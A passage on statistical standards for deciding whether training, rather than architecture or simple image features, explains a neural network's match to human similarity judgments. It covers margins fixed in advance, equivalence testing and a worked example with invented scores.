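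One rule is to credit learning only if the trained network scores higher than every baseline, whether pixels, simple features or untrained networks. This prevents a researcher from claiming credit by choosing a weak baseline. If each comparison is tested separately at the 5% level, no further correction for multiple tests is necessary, because the network must pass all of them. But the rule gives researchers a reason to include fewer baselines, since each addition can make it harder to pass. It also tests whether the grouping requires learning, rather than whether the network learned it. A network may have learned to group classes by texture even if a fixed texture measurement scores just as high.

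**Fixing a margin in advance** means requiring the whole confidence interval for the gap to lie above a minimum, such as 0.05. More data then makes the verdict more reliable without making a trivial gap count. The size of the margin is a matter of judgment, and a margin for rank correlations has no meaning for odd-one-out accuracy. One sensible guide is how much the score changes with choices unrelated to learning. In Leutenegger's V1 study, recalibrating batch normalisation in an untrained network changed its score by 0.047, so a margin of 0.01 would have been too small there. The analyst has to choose the margin before seeing the scores, because a margin chosen afterwards could be set low enough for almost any result to pass.

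**A set share of the distance from baseline to ceiling.** With $B$ for the baseline score and $C$ for the ceiling, the rule might require

$$\frac{T-B}{C-B} \geq 0.5$$

Dividing the gap by the distance from the baseline to the ceiling accounts for how much room the baseline leaves. Under a ceiling of 0.85, a rise from 0.60 to 0.80 covers 80% of the available distance, while a rise from 0.10 to 0.30 covers only 27%, although both gaps are 0.20. But any error in the ceiling also affects this share, and the share becomes unstable when the baseline is already close to the ceiling. Using the share to decide whether to credit learning can also mean dismissing a large, well-measured effect just because the network is still far from human level, which confuses how much the network learned with how much it has left to learn.

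A margin fixed in advance is the most defensible of the four for a yes-or-no decision, because it accounts for both the size and the uncertainty of the gap and doesn't depend on a ceiling. The share is more useful as a description reported alongside it.

### Claims that learning adds nothing

A researcher may instead want to argue that the hierarchy was already there and training added nothing. A gap that is not statistically significant does not establish this, because the study may have been too small to detect a real one. An experiment can show that the gap is smaller than some margin, though not that it is exactly zero.

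Equivalence testing checks whether a gap is smaller than a chosen margin. It replaces the usual null hypothesis of no gap with the hypothesis that the gap is at least as large as the margin in either direction. The analyst runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a gap above the margin and one to rule out a gap below its negative. If both succeed at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between these two limits. Both limits matter because training can lower a hierarchy score, as happens in neural collapse.

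With a margin of 0.05, three invented results would lead to different conclusions:

| Gap | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.06 to 0.10 | Undecided |
| 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 | Training adds something, but less than the margin |
| 0.12 | 0.07 to 0.17 | Training adds more than the margin |

The first two rows have the same gap, but it is statistically significant only in the second. An analyst who looked only at significance would conclude that learning made no difference in the first case and did in the second. Equivalence testing shows that the first case is inconclusive and that the difference in the second, though significant, is negligible by the chosen standard.

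Even a successful equivalence test applies only to the score it tested. For example, a rank correlation can show no gap even when training has greatly strengthened groups already present in the pixels.

### Four systems compared

In this invented example, researchers score four systems by their rank correlation with human similarity judgments of 60 classes. They train 20 networks, keep each one's starting weights as its untrained version, and resample both classes and seeds. The noise ceiling is 0.70. Before looking at the scores, they set a margin of 0.05 and a required share of one half.

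| System | Score | 95% interval | Trained score minus this score | 95% interval of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0.18 | 0.10 to 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.19 to 0.37 |
| Simple features | 0.38 | 0.29 to 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.15 |
| Untrained network | 0.34 | 0.26 to 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.18 |
| Trained network | 0.46 | 0.38 to 0.54 | – | – |

The intervals for the trained network and the simple features overlap from 0.38 to 0.47, but the interval for their gap excludes zero. Both systems are scored on the same classes, so a bootstrap draw of easy classes raises both scores. Subtracting one score from the other within each draw therefore cancels much of the variation. Judging the gap by whether the two error bars overlap ignores this shared variation.

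| Rule | Result | Credit learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Significant difference from the untrained network | The gap's interval starts at 0.06 | Yes |
| Higher than the strongest baseline | The gap to simple features starts at 0.01 | Yes, narrowly |
| Higher than the strongest baseline by at least 0.05 | The same interval extends below 0.05 | No |
| Half the distance from the strongest baseline to the ceiling | 0.08 out of 0.32, or 25% | No |

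The verdicts also depend on the choice of baselines. Without the simple features, the untrained network would be the strongest baseline, and the trained network would pass the margin rule because its gap of 0.06 exceeds 0.05. It would still cover only a third of the distance from the baseline to the ceiling. With pixels as the only baseline, it would cover 54% of the distance, and its gap would also clear zero and the margin. So researchers who never ran an untrained network could report a result that met every standard they were able to apply.

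Training raised this architecture's score by more than the margin, so learning deserves credit for part of the trained network's match with people. It remains unclear whether the match needs learned features, because fixed image measurements came within 0.08 of the trained network's score. The scores also don't support the claim that the trained network is no better than those measurements. The 90% interval for the gap runs from about 0.02 to 0.14, so an equivalence test with a margin of 0.05 would fail.

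More classes could settle the question. If the gap to simple features stayed at 0.08, its interval would have to shrink from ±0.07 to less than ±0.03 for the trained network to pass the margin rule. That would take about 330 classes, more than five times the current number, if classes were the main source of uncertainty.
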